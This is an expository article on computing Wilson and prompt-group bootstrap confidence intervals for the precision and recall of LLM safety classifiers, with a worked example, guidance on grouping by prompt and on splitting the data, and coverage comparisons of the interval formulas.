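# Wilson and prompt-group bootstrap intervals for the precision and recall of safety classifiers

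## What precision, recall and their intervals say about a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. A "harmful" label is called a flag. Developers use these classifiers to filter a large language model's inputs and outputs. In its developer documentation, Google describes input classifiers, which screen out requests that might lead the model to break an application's policies, and output classifiers, which catch generated text that breaks them.

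A safety classifier's recall is the share of harmful examples that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. Developers compute both from a limited set of labelled examples, often a few hundred, and both would differ somewhat on another set of the same size. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, treats every example as independent. The prompt-group bootstrap repeatedly resamples prompts, keeping each prompt's examples together, and recomputes the metric each time. When many examples share a prompt, the two methods can give clearly different ranges for the same data, and the bootstrap range is usually wider.

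### Held-out sets, and why they are small

A classifier's precision and recall depend on whether the harmful label applies to the prompt alone or to the prompt and response together. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses and another starts listing steps. A classifier that reads only the prompt must give both cases the same label, but one that also reads the response can tell them apart. About 53% of the 6,000 prompts in their corpus carried a malicious label, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the seven models they tested.

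To measure a classifier, developers need a held-out set of labelled examples that they use only for measurement, not for training or setting the threshold. (Most classifiers produce a score and flag examples that score above the threshold.) A threshold tuned on particular examples tends to look better on those examples than on new ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore chose each threshold on 5,236 validation pairs of prompt and response, froze it, and only then computed precision and recall on 6,998 test pairs. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in companies, also selects thresholds on development data and freezes them before evaluating on 375 separate cases.

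Held-out sets stay small partly because careful labelling takes so long. For *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral candidates with domain expertise labelled 173 high-risk scientific queries. Each query took 1.47 hours on average to annotate, plus 0.62 hours for every round of cross-review. A single pass without review comes to about 254 hours. Scientific hazards are presumably among the slowest items to label, and a plain refusal takes far less time to judge. A language model can do the labelling faster, as one did for most of the Mishra corpus, but someone still has to check its labels against human ones. In that corpus, humans labelled 1,050 of the 41,944 pairs.

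Harmful cases are also rare. In the Mishra test set, 3.56% of pairs were harmful (roughly 249 of 6,998), so a random sample of 200 pairs would contain about seven harmful ones. Many teams therefore collect harmful examples on purpose. *Bloom* (2025), a study of a language-model agent for behaviour change, tested its safety filters on sets with equal numbers of safe and harmful examples. The team had already tuned the filters on the validation data, so it solicited the 100 examples in its final test set from ten outside researchers.

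In practice, "truly harmful" means "labelled harmful", and labellers disagree. Two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people re-annotate prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, and 27.5% of those prompts received a different harmful-or-harmless label. The *Bloom* team found that 7 of its 100 test examples were mislabelled, all of them harmful messages that the outside researchers had marked safe. Neither the Wilson interval nor the prompt-group bootstrap accounts for labelling errors, because both take the labels as given and measure only the uncertainty from which examples were sampled.

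### Four counts and two denominators

Each example in a held-out set has a label of safe or unsafe, and the classifier either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. A confusion matrix is a table of how many examples have each outcome.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Labelled harmless | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

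A false negative is a missed harm and a false positive is a false alarm. In these terms:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Accuracy, the share of all examples that the classifier gets right, is misleading when harm is rare. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990, while a model that catches 80 of the 100 positives scores only 0.949 because it also raises 495 false alarms. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that warn of risky agent behaviour. Their accuracy can stay high because they correctly ignore many harmless records, even when they miss much of the risk.

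People report precision and recall together because a poor classifier can score high on either one alone. A classifier can reach high precision by flagging only the few most blatant cases, as *TRACE* (2026) warns in its evaluation of guardrail models. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1.

Precision and recall have different denominators, so estimating them requires different data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit that could measure only precision. A classifier scored training documents for severity from 0 to 5, with scores of 3 and above treated as harmful, and the audit checked samples of the documents at or above that threshold. Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored as severe, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign, so precision was clearly poor. The paper acknowledges that recall remained unknown, since nobody had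 looked for harmful documents below the threshold.

The sample size for each metric is its denominator, not the total size of the held-out set. This is the number of harmful examples for recall and the number of flagged examples for precision. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of a developer who expects a recall of 0.90 and wants a 90% confidence interval that extends no more than 0.05 to either side. The developer needs 99 harmful examples, which means labelling 396 texts if a quarter of them are harmful. At the 3.56% rate in the Mishra test set, finding 99 harmful examples would take about 2,800 labelled pairs. All of these figures assume that the examples are independent.

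The sample size for recall is the number of harmful examples in the held-out set, so it is the same for every classifier that a team tests on that set. The sample size for precision is the number of examples the classifier flags, which can differ greatly between classifiers and is unknown until each one is run.

Precision also depends on how common harmful examples are in the held-out set. Baygin and colleagues take a classifier that catches 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones, and vary only the share of positive cases. Precision is 0.889 when half the cases are positive and 0.008 when one in a thousand is. A team that enriches its held-out set with harmful examples gets a better estimate of recall, but its precision figure will not apply to ordinary traffic.

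### Point estimates, intervals and coverage

A recall of 0.90 on a held-out set is a point estimate, a single value computed from that set. The true value is the classifier's recall over the whole population of examples the set represents, and we can't determine it exactly from a finite set. How far off the estimate can be depends heavily on the sample size. For an accuracy of 0.950, Baygin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.835 to 0.986 with 40 test cases and 0.943 to 0.956 with 4,000.

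The "95%" describes the method, not any one interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace the idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If we repeatedly drew a fresh held-out set and computed an interval with the same valid 95% method, the intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time, on average. This frequency is called the method's coverage.

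An interval's actual coverage can be well below its stated level. A simulation can check this by fixing a true value, generating many samples from it, and counting how many of the resulting intervals contain it. Anglin simulated the Wald interval, the formula in most introductory textbooks, and found that coverage was often below 0.90, and sometimes 0.60 or lower, for high proportions and fewer than 50 examples. People test safety classifiers under similar conditions, with high proportions and few examples.

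The 95% in a 95% confidence interval refers to how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true value. Most readers mistake it for the chance that the true value lies inside the particular interval they are reading. Once a developer has computed an interval for recall, both its ends and the true recall are fixed numbers, so the interval either contains the true recall or does not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the confidence procedure, which is random and has a coverage rate, from the confidence interval, which is one observed result of that procedure. Greenland and colleagues explain that a probability statement about the true value also requires a prior distribution, meaning an assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in. If a second team repeats the test under ideal conditions with a set of the same size,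 its point estimate has about an 83% chance, not 95%, of falling inside the first team's 95% interval.

The misreading is extremely common among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews about a dozen studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret intervals, with more than 5,700 participants in total. In the best-known study, Hoekstra and colleagues showed 562 Dutch students and researchers an interval from 0.1 to 0.4 and six false statements about it, including that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying in that range. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised the wording of that test, so the 2% may be too low, but studies that asked different questions found similar misunderstandings.

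It is safer to read an interval for recall as the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the held-out data, provided the method's assumptions hold. For example, a method that assumes independent examples does not guarantee 95% coverage when the examples are dependent.

This matters in practice at a safety gate, a rule that lets a team deploy a classifier only if a measured metric meets a set threshold. Some gates are informal. The *Bloom* team wanted to catch nearly all harmful messages, measured recall of at least 0.96 on every split under a relaxed definition of recall, and took this as grounds to go ahead with a field study. *READY or Not* computes a lower confidence bound from its held-out cases as part of deciding whether an agent qualifies. The reliability of a gate that uses such a bound depends on the method used to compute it.

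### A worked example

For example, a held-out set might have 40 prompts with 5 responses each, or 200 examples in total. All the responses to 12 of the prompts are harmful, and all the responses to the other 28 are harmless. The classifier misses all 5 harmful responses to one of the 12 prompts, wrongly flags one response to each of 5 prompts among the other 28, and labels the rest correctly.

| Prompts | Number of prompts | Responses | Flagged | Not flagged |
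|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, all responses caught | 11 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Harmful, all responses missed | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Harmless, one false alarm each | 5 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless, no false alarms | 23 | 115 | 0 | 115 |
| Total | 40 | 200 | 60 | 140 |

The classifier produces 55 true positives, 5 false negatives, 5 false positives and 135 true negatives. Recall is 55/(55 + 5) = 55/60 = 0.917. Precision is 55/(55 + 5), which is also 0.917. The two point estimates and their sample sizes match, but all five false negatives come from a single prompt, while the five false positives come from five different prompts.

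Harmful responses make up 30% of the held-out set, a much larger share than in the Mishra test set. If only 3.56% of responses were harmful and the classifier kept the same error rates, its precision would drop from the 0.917 measured on the held-out set to about 0.49.

Real data are also less uniform than this example, in which all five responses to each prompt are of the same kind. In the Mishra corpus, 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. Several responses from a single model may well resemble each other more than responses from different models do.

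The recall figure is sensitive to a change in a single prompt. If the sample had included another harmful prompt that the classifier handles well instead of the one it missed, recall would have been 60/60. If two of the twelve harmful prompts had been that difficult, recall would have been 50/60, or 0.833. Recall changes by five responses at a time because the classifier catches either all or none of the responses to each harmful prompt in this set. Do the 60 harmful responses then count as 60 pieces of evidence about recall, or as 12?

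## Choosing which examples to treat as one group

A prompt group, which statisticians call a cluster, is the set of all examples in a held-out set that derive from one prompt. If recall is measured on 60 responses to 12 prompts, the sample is the 12 prompts when the developer wants to know how the classifier will handle harmful prompts that nobody has written yet. The sample is the 60 responses when the developer cares only about further responses to those same prompts.

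### How examples come to share a prompt

The simplest way to form a group is to sample several responses to the same prompt from one model. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had the model Alpaca-7B respond several times to each of a set of red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful output. Crowdworkers then labelled each prompt-response pair as safe or unsafe. About three-quarters of the prompts in the first release have three responses, a fifth have six, and the rest have more.

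Developers also give the same prompts to several models. Ji and colleagues used 140 prompts and four models when they compared their classifier's labels with human labels, and Mishra and colleagues used 6,000 prompts and seven models. Such sets contain several times as many examples as prompts.

| Labelled set | Pairs of prompt and response | Distinct prompts | Pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
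| BeaverTails, first release | 30,207 | 7,774 | 3.9 |
| BeaverTails, second release | 99,734 | 16,851 | 5.9 |
| BeaverTails, four-model comparison | 560 | 140 | 4.0 |
| Mishra and colleagues, whole corpus | 41,944 | 6,000 | 7.0 |

Responses to the same prompt can have a lot in common even when they come from different models. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied 5,000 prompts with several candidate responses each, most of them from differently configured versions of one model. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference quality scores, and differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for the other 19%. Those scores measure quality rather than harm, so the split could be quite different for a safety classifier's errors. Landesberg resampled by prompt for every interval.

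Translation also turns one source item into several examples. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a safety classifier, uses a model to translate every item in its English safety and attack benchmarks into eight other languages. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduces a test set of 29,000 samples in 17 languages, built partly from translations of WildGuardMix. If every item appeared in all 17 languages, there would be only about 1,700 source items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the translations of one question as a cluster, and counts 250 clusters among the 2,500 questions of MGSM, a multilingual maths test.

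Paraphrases of a prompt also belong in one group, as do prompts made from the same template. A script that fills "How do I get past the lock on a ___?" with twenty objects produces twenty prompts that share one idea. The turns of a conversation belong together because each later turn depends on the earlier ones. Ji and colleagues avoided this dependence by keeping only the first question of each red-team conversation.

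### New prompts, or new responses to the same prompts

Anglin's test is whether the labelled texts are all the texts the classifier will be used on or only a sample of them. For a safety classifier, it helps to apply this test separately to prompts and responses.

Suppose the 40 prompts in the worked example are fixed, and the claim is about new responses to them. This would suit a product that offers users a closed menu of prompts. The matching bootstrap redraws five responses within each prompt. Recall stays at 55/60 in every redraw, because the classifier caught all five responses to eleven of the harmful prompts and missed all five to the twelfth. Precision varies, because five harmless prompts each have one false alarm among their five responses, and a redraw can pick that response several times or leave it out.

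If the claim is about new prompts, the bootstrap redraws whole prompts. The missed prompt can then turn up twice or drop out altogether, and recall changes each time. So the same 200 labels give a recall interval of zero width for one claim and a wide interval for the other. (The zero width is too optimistic even for the closed menu, since five misses out of five do not prove that the classifier would miss a sixth response.)

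Most safety classifiers receive prompts that strangers write, so claims about their precision and recall are usually about new prompts. Miller builds this into the analysis by assuming that the test questions come from a much larger, unseen population. When questions come in related groups, Miller assumes that the groups are drawn independently.

At the other extreme, a held-out set can be the whole population of interest. If a team has labelled every response its product gave to the closed menu last month, and wants recall for that month only, 55/60 is the recall. There is no sampling uncertainty for an interval to describe, although the labels may still be wrong.

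### When grouping is the wrong choice

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) calls it a misconception that researchers should compute both intervals and keep the wider one to be safe. The paper is about regression in economics, but its simplest example is estimating a population mean from a sample average, and recall is also a mean, of ones for catches and zeros for misses. If researchers draw individuals at random from the whole population, the ordinary standard error is valid however much people in the same state resemble each other, so grouping by state would widen the interval unnecessarily.

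For a mean, the choice of groups depends on whether the sample was drawn in two stages, first clusters and then units within them. In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) explained that this matters because the population contains clusters that the sample does not.

Two held-out sets for a safety classifier can look alike but need different intervals because their examples were sampled differently. If a team draws 200 exchanges at random from a month of logs, an ungrouped interval is right for that month's traffic. A few exchanges may share a popular prompt, but each was drawn independently. If a team instead picks 40 prompts and samples five responses to each, it should group the examples by prompt, because it never saw most of the prompts it wants to make a claim about.

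The older, model-based approach would group the first team's data, even if the individual examples are a random sample. It assumes that every cluster has its own random effect and that a repeated sample would draw new effects. Abadie and colleagues object that this approach requires the researcher to make assumptions about the structure of unobserved errors. The approach seems more reasonable if the first team wants to draw conclusions about next month's traffic, when different prompts may be popular.

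Needless grouping can make the standard error much too large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the relation between college attendance and earnings for 2,632,838 people in the 2000 US census, grouped into the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. The standard error was 0.0012 without grouping and 0.0269 with it. Their own method, which takes into account that no state was missing from the sample, gave 0.0035.

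In a safety test, harm categories are the groups most like states. The BeaverTails comparison has 140 prompts, ten in each of 14 categories. Resampling whole categories would add uncertainty about which categories were included, but the set includes all 14 on purpose. The prompt is therefore the better unit to resample, unless someone wants to claim that the classifier handles kinds of harm outside the list.

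There are also cases in between. Abadie and colleagues write $q$ for the share of the population's clusters that the sample includes, and show that the variance of their estimate is

$$V(q) = q \, V(1) + (1 - q) \, V_{\text{cluster}}$$

where $V(1)$ is the variance when every cluster is in the sample and $V_{\text{cluster}}$ is the variance that conventional grouping gives. They derived this for treatment effects, but the same reasoning applies to recall. Possible harmful prompts are practically unlimited, so $q$ is close to 0 and full grouping is right. If a team tested 300 of the 400 templates in a closed library, $q$ would be 0.75, and a fully grouped interval would be too wide.

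The labels contain no information about $q$. As Abadie and colleagues point out, a team can't tell from the sample alone whether it needs to adjust for clustered sampling, so it has to know how its prompts were collected.

### Near-duplicates, nested groups and crossed groups

Prompt identifiers don't always show which examples belong together, because two red-teamers can submit the same question in slightly different words and get two identifiers. Comparing digests (short fingerprints computed from the text) finds only exact copies, since changing one character changes the digest. To find paraphrases, a team needs a measure of similarity and a person to read the close pairs. Merging similar prompts also tends to create chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, and with a loose similarity cutoff, much of the dataset can end up in a single group.

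Prompts may also share an author. The *Bloom* team's final 100 test examples came from ten outside researchers. Each researcher presumably has favourite topics and phrasings, even if the messages are quite different. If the claim covers messages from other people, there is a case for treating the set as ten groups, one per researcher.

Groups are nested when each small group sits inside one larger group, as responses do inside prompts and prompts inside templates. *EduPluginBench* (Kadir, 2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in AI-generated educational software, has 30 written specifications, four clean packages for each, and 1,440 faulty variants made from those 120 packages. Kadir found that extra checks raised defect recall by 74.7 percentage points, with an interval of 73.4 to 75.8 calculated by grouping the variants by specification. Grouping at the top level also accounts for similarity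 within the smaller groups, because two variants of one package always share a specification.

Kadir used a Wilson interval on the clean packages to bound the false-alarm rate. The checks rejected none of the 120, which gives an upper bound of 3.1% if the packages are independent. If the four packages for each specification always passed or failed together, there would be only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be 11.4%. Kadir built the four packages to differ in structure, so 11.4% is a worst case.

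Most prompt-response pairs in the second BeaverTails release have labels from several crowdworkers, so the release holds 333,963 annotations of 99,734 pairs. Treating each annotation as a separate example would give about 20 rows per prompt.

In a nested set, the bootstrap should resample the highest level that is a sample of something larger. If a team wrote ten templates to stand for the many that attackers might use, it should resample templates. If those ten are the only templates the product ever uses, it should keep them all and resample the prompts within them.

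Crossed groups are harder to handle. When every prompt goes to every model, two examples can share a prompt, a model or neither, and no single grouping captures both kinds of sharing. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had a similar problem with 5,300 rows of data on 394 questions. The rows came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who each ran language models on overlapping sets of questions. Redrawing participants accounts for rows that share a participant but not for rows from different participants that share a question, so Ding also ran a bootstrap that redrew questions.

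For one model on competition maths, Ding estimated a correlation of 0.59 between how consistently the model gave an answer and whether the answer was right. Resampling participants and then questions within each participant gave an interval of 0.37 to 0.75. Resampling questions alone gave a narrower interval of 0.53 to 0.65.

With the Mishra corpus, redrawing prompts would keep the same seven models in every redraw, so the interval would describe new prompts answered by those seven models. If the classifier performs poorly on the way one of them phrases its answers, that weakness is present in every redraw, but the interval doesn't account for an eighth model whose answers the classifier handles even worse. A developer could redraw models as well, but seven is a small sample. Naming the models and giving recall for each is usually more informative.

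### Splitting the data by prompt

The same groups also matter when splitting the data for training and testing. If some responses to a prompt are in the training data and others are in the held-out set, the classifier can learn to recognise the prompt. Anglin advises splitting nested data at the highest level, so that no group has texts in both sets. The data used to set the threshold need the same separation.

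The number of pairs in the BeaverTails test split doesn't show how many prompts it contains or whether they also appear in the training data. *SAFETY-J* (2024), which uses the split to evaluate a safety classifier, gives its size as 3,021 pairs, 1,733 of them unsafe. That is almost exactly a tenth of the first release. If the split were a tenth of the prompts with all their responses, it would contain about 780 prompts, none of them in the training data. If it were a random tenth of the pairs, it would contain roughly 2,500 prompts, about three times as many, but nearly all of them would have other responses in the training data.

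A grouped interval cannot correct for prompts that appear in both the training and held-out data. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful responses to prompts it saw in training and 75% of harmful responses to new ones. If every held-out prompt also appears in the training data, the recalls computed from the bootstrap samples will cluster around 95%. Grouping may widen the interval, but it will still be centred near 95% instead of 75%. Adding more held-out responses to prompts seen in training makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around 95% and becomes less likely to include 75%.

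Translated data are easy to split wrongly. The *PolyGuard* training and test data both include translations from WildGuardMix. Anyone who builds datasets this way has to split the English items before translating them, or the Spanish version of a test prompt may end up in the training data.

Anglin allows one exception, when the classifier will be used only on texts from groups already in the data. Learning the peculiarities of those groups is then useful, and a split by group may be unnecessary. For the closed menu of 40 prompts, a team could train on some responses to each prompt and test on others.

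### A short procedure

1. Record where each example came from when collecting it. A column for the source prompt is the minimum. The template, author, conversation, language and responding model each deserve a column too, since they are hard to reconstruct later.
2. Decide whether the claim is about new prompts, and choose the unit to resample.
3. Count the groups that contain at least one harmful example and the groups that contain at least one flag. Recall depends on the first number and precision on the second.
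4. Repeat the calculation with a coarser grouping and see whether the interval grows.

In the worked example, 12 of the 40 prompt groups contain harmful responses and 16 contain flags (11 harmful prompts and five harmless ones). Recall is therefore based on 12 prompts and precision on 16, even though their denominators match. Groups can also contribute unequally, because some prompts produce more harmful responses or more flags than others, even when every prompt has the same number of responses.

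Suppose the 12 harmful prompts came from four templates, three prompts each, and the classifier missed only the three prompts from one template. Recall would be 0.75. Its standard deviation over redraws would be about 0.125 when redrawing the 12 prompts and 0.217 when redrawing the four templates, which are the coarser grouping. This increase means the failures cluster by template.

With the single missed prompt in the worked example, the two figures are 0.080 and 0.072, so the coarser grouping makes little practical difference. This is weak evidence that templates don't matter, because one failure isn't enough to tell whether failures cluster, and four groups are very few to resample.

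If the interval widens under the coarser grouping, the choice of grouping matters for this held-out set, and the team should find out how the templates were chosen. The widening does not by itself mean that the coarser grouping is right, for the reason Abadie and colleagues give. If the templates represent a larger set of possible templates, the team should use the wider interval. If they are the complete set, the team should keep every template and redraw only the prompts within each one.

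## Computing Wilson intervals for precision and recall

The Wilson interval for recall treats the 60 harmful responses in the worked example as independent draws and requires only the number of harmful responses and the number the classifier caught. It is useful even when responses share prompts, because a developer can compare it with the prompt-group bootstrap interval to see how much the grouping changes the result. *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927) apparently introduced the method.

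### From a test to an interval

Suppose the classifier's true recall is $p$. Across independent samples of $n$ harmful examples, the observed recall $\hat p$ varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, called the standard error. The score test divides the difference between $\hat p$ and $p$ by this standard error. It rejects $p$ at the 5% level if the result is below $-1.96$ or above $1.96$, because a standard normal variable falls outside that range only 5% of the time.

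If the true recall is $p = 0.80$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/60} = 0.052$. The observed recall of 0.917 is 2.26 standard errors above 0.80, so we reject that value. A true recall of 0.85 is 1.45 standard errors away, so we keep it. The Wilson interval is the set of all values we would keep.

There is no need to try them one at a time. The ends of the interval are the two values of $p$ at which the gap is exactly $z = 1.96$ standard errors. Squaring both sides gives

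$$n(\hat p - p)^2 = z^2\, p(1-p)$$

which is a quadratic in $p$:

$$(n + z^2)\,p^2 - (2n\hat p + z^2)\,p + n\hat p^2 = 0$$

Its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With $s$ for the number of successes and $f$ for the number of failures, so that $n = s + f$, they are

$$\frac{s + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{s f}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For recall, a success is a true positive and a failure is a false negative. In the worked example, $s = 55$, $f = 5$, $n = 60$ and $z^2 = 3.84$.

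- The centre is $(55 + 1.92)/(60 + 3.84) = 0.8916$.
- The square root is $\sqrt{55 \times 5/60 + 0.96} = 2.354$.
- The half-width is $1.96 \times 2.354/63.84 = 0.0723$.

The 95% Wilson interval for recall therefore runs from 0.819 to 0.964. For precision, the failures are false positives instead of false negatives. There are also five false positives, so the interval for precision is the same.

In Python, the SciPy library computes a Wilson interval in one line: `binomtest(k=55, n=60).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")`. If you omit `method`, SciPy returns the Clopper-Pearson interval instead.

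### The pull towards one half

The interval extends 0.097 below the observed recall of 0.917 but only 0.047 above it, and its centre is 0.892. It is asymmetric because the score test uses a different standard error for each value of $p$. For a sample of 60, the standard error would be 0.050 if the true recall were 0.819, but only 0.024 if it were 0.964. In both cases, the observed recall is as far from the true recall as the test allows.

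Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, rewrite the centre as a weighted average of the observed proportion and one half:

$$(1 - w)\,\hat p + w \cdot \tfrac12, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2}$$

The interval's midpoint is the recall we would get by adding about four imaginary examples to the data, half of them successes and half failures. It is a weighted average of the observed recall and one half, where one half gets a weight of 6% with 60 real examples, 28% with ten, and about 1% with 400. The point estimate of recall is still 0.917, and 0.892 is only the midpoint of the interval.

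### What goes wrong with the textbook interval

The textbook Wald interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, comes from nearly the same test as the Wilson interval, but uses the standard error at the observed proportion for every candidate value of $p$. For 55 out of 60, it gives 0.847 to 0.987.

Both ends of the Wald interval are too high. It includes a true recall of 0.98, although a classifier with that recall would miss five or more of 60 positives only 0.7% of the time. It also excludes a true recall of 0.83, although a classifier with that recall would miss five or fewer about 4.5% of the time, which isn't especially rare.

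With fewer errors the formula breaks down visibly. For 60 examples with one, two or three misses, the upper end of the Wald interval is above 1, which is impossible for a proportion. With no misses the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, as though 60 successes proved that the classifier never fails. The Wilson interval for 60 out of 60 is 0.940 to 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in intervals for real models on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the Wald formula in large samples.)

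Agresti and Coull show that the main problem with the Wald interval is that it is centred on the observed proportion even when the distribution is badly skewed. Shortness is mostly not the problem, since the Wilson interval is even shorter whenever the observed proportion is between 0.15 and 0.85. In the worked example, the Wilson interval is slightly longer, at 0.145 against 0.140 for the Wald interval.

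Textbooks usually warn against using the Wald formula without enough data. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) collects these warnings from 11 popular texts. One common version requires at least five successes and five failures, which the worked example barely meets. Brown and colleagues consider such rules useless. With 40 examples and a true proportion of 0.5, we expect about 20 successes and 20 failures, but the 95% Wald interval contains the true proportion only 91.9% of the time.

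### Coverage when examples are independent

Coverage can also change abruptly with the sample size. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the true error rate is 0.005, and the coverage of the 95% Wald interval drops from 0.945 with 591 examples to 0.792 with 592. When a sample contains exactly one error, the interval's upper end is just above 0.005 with 591 examples and just below it with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one error, so adding a single example makes the interval miss the true value in all of them.

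Some of this unevenness is unavoidable because a count can only take whole values. The Wilson interval's coverage is also uneven, but much less so. Agresti and Coull calculated exact coverage for every true value between 0 and 1 and averaged the results. With 15 examples, the average was 0.819 for the 95% Wald interval and 0.953 for the Wilson. With 100 examples, the averages were 0.922 and 0.951.

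Developers of safety classifiers hope for a recall above 0.9, so an average over all values from 0 to 1 may not be relevant to them. Agresti and Coull also averaged over values concentrated near 0.1, which by symmetry covers values near 0.9, and got similar results. Anglin tested high values directly in a simulation that drew independent samples of 10 to 250 examples at true values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and compared several formulas with bootstrap intervals. The simplest bootstrap method was the percentile bootstrap, which redraws individual examples (2,000 times here), recomputes the metric each time and keeps the middle 95% of the results.

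At a true value of 0.95 with 20 examples, the Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap each had a coverage of 0.66. Almost all of the failures came from samples with no errors, which occur about 36% of the time in this setting. Resampling from 20 successes can only produce 20 successes, so the bootstrap interval collapses to the single point 1, as the Wald interval does. With ten examples, coverage fell to about 0.4 for both.

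The lowest coverage Anglin found for the Wilson interval was 0.89, at a true value of 0.95 with 11 examples. When a sample of 11 contains two errors, the interval's upper end is 0.949, which again narrowly misses the true value, and about 10% of samples contain two or more errors. With 12 examples, two errors give an upper end of 0.953, so the interval includes the true value. Most of the other Wilson coverages were within 0.025 of the nominal 0.95.

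Anglin's highest true value was 0.95, and the Wilson interval's coverage is worst above that. Agresti and Coull report that with ten examples, coverage drops to 0.835 at a true value of 0.982. With 100 examples, the lowest coverage is 0.838, at a true value of 0.998. When the true value is that close to 1, even one error in the sample puts the whole interval below it, so coverage equals the chance of seeing no errors. With 60 examples, coverage is lowest at a true recall of about 0.997. Coverage this low is confined to a narrow range, and with 50 examples it is below 0.90 for only 0.3% of possible true values. Still, a team that believes its classifier catches 99.7% of harmful responses shouldn't rely on the nominal 95% with a sample of 50 or 60.

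Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true values at random from between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each value at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They repeated this with five random seeds. At 100 items, the 95% Wald interval had 92.5% coverage, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull calculated in 1998. The bootstrap's coverage was also too low, even with 10,000 resamples, but the Wilson interval did well at every size.

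When a developer uses an interval to judge whether a classifier is safe enough, the direction in which the interval misses the true recall matters as much as how often it misses. With a true recall of 0.90 and 60 independent harmful examples, a direct binomial calculation gives the Wilson interval 95.2% coverage. The interval lies entirely above the true recall in 1.4% of samples, making the classifier look better than it is, and entirely below it in the other 3.4%. The Wald interval's coverage is only slightly lower, at 94.1%, but it lies entirely above the true recall in 5.3% of samples. The Wilson interval errs on the cautious side when recall is high because it is pulled towards one half.

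### Other intervals for independent data

Several other formulas avoid the Wald interval's faults. The table applies them to the worked example.

| Interval | Method | 95% interval for 55 of 60 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Standard error at the observed proportion | 0.847 to 0.987 | 0.140 |
| Wilson | Inverts the score test | 0.819 to 0.964 | 0.145 |
| Agresti-Coull | Adds two successes and two failures, then uses the Wald formula | 0.814 to 0.967 | 0.153 |
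| Clopper-Pearson | Inverts a test based on exact binomial probabilities | 0.816 to 0.972 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | Takes the middle 95% of a Beta(56, 6) distribution | 0.819 to 0.963 | 0.144 |

Agresti and Coull proposed the "add two successes and two failures" rule for students who might find the Wilson formula off-putting. It works because $z^2$ is close to 4, which makes the centre almost the same as Wilson's. For 55 successes out of 60, the rule applies the Wald formula to 57 successes out of 64. Coverage tends to be slightly above 95%, and the intervals are somewhat long for the coverage they achieve. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) analysed four alternatives to Wald, including Wilson but not Clopper-Pearson, in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, and found that Agresti-Coull intervals were the longest on average.

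The Clopper-Pearson interval is often called exact. Its coverage is never below 95% for independent data, whatever the true value, but this guarantee makes it wider than necessary most of the time. Agresti and Coull calculated an average coverage of 0.980 with 15 examples and 0.969 with 50. In their 2001 paper, Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and a poor choice for anyone who does not need the guarantee. They add that there are better exact methods even for those who do. Some safety teams might reasonably want the guarantee, particularly if they expect a recall close to 1, where the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 95%. In the worked example, switching from Wilson to Clopper-Pearson only moves the lower end from 0.819 to 0.816.

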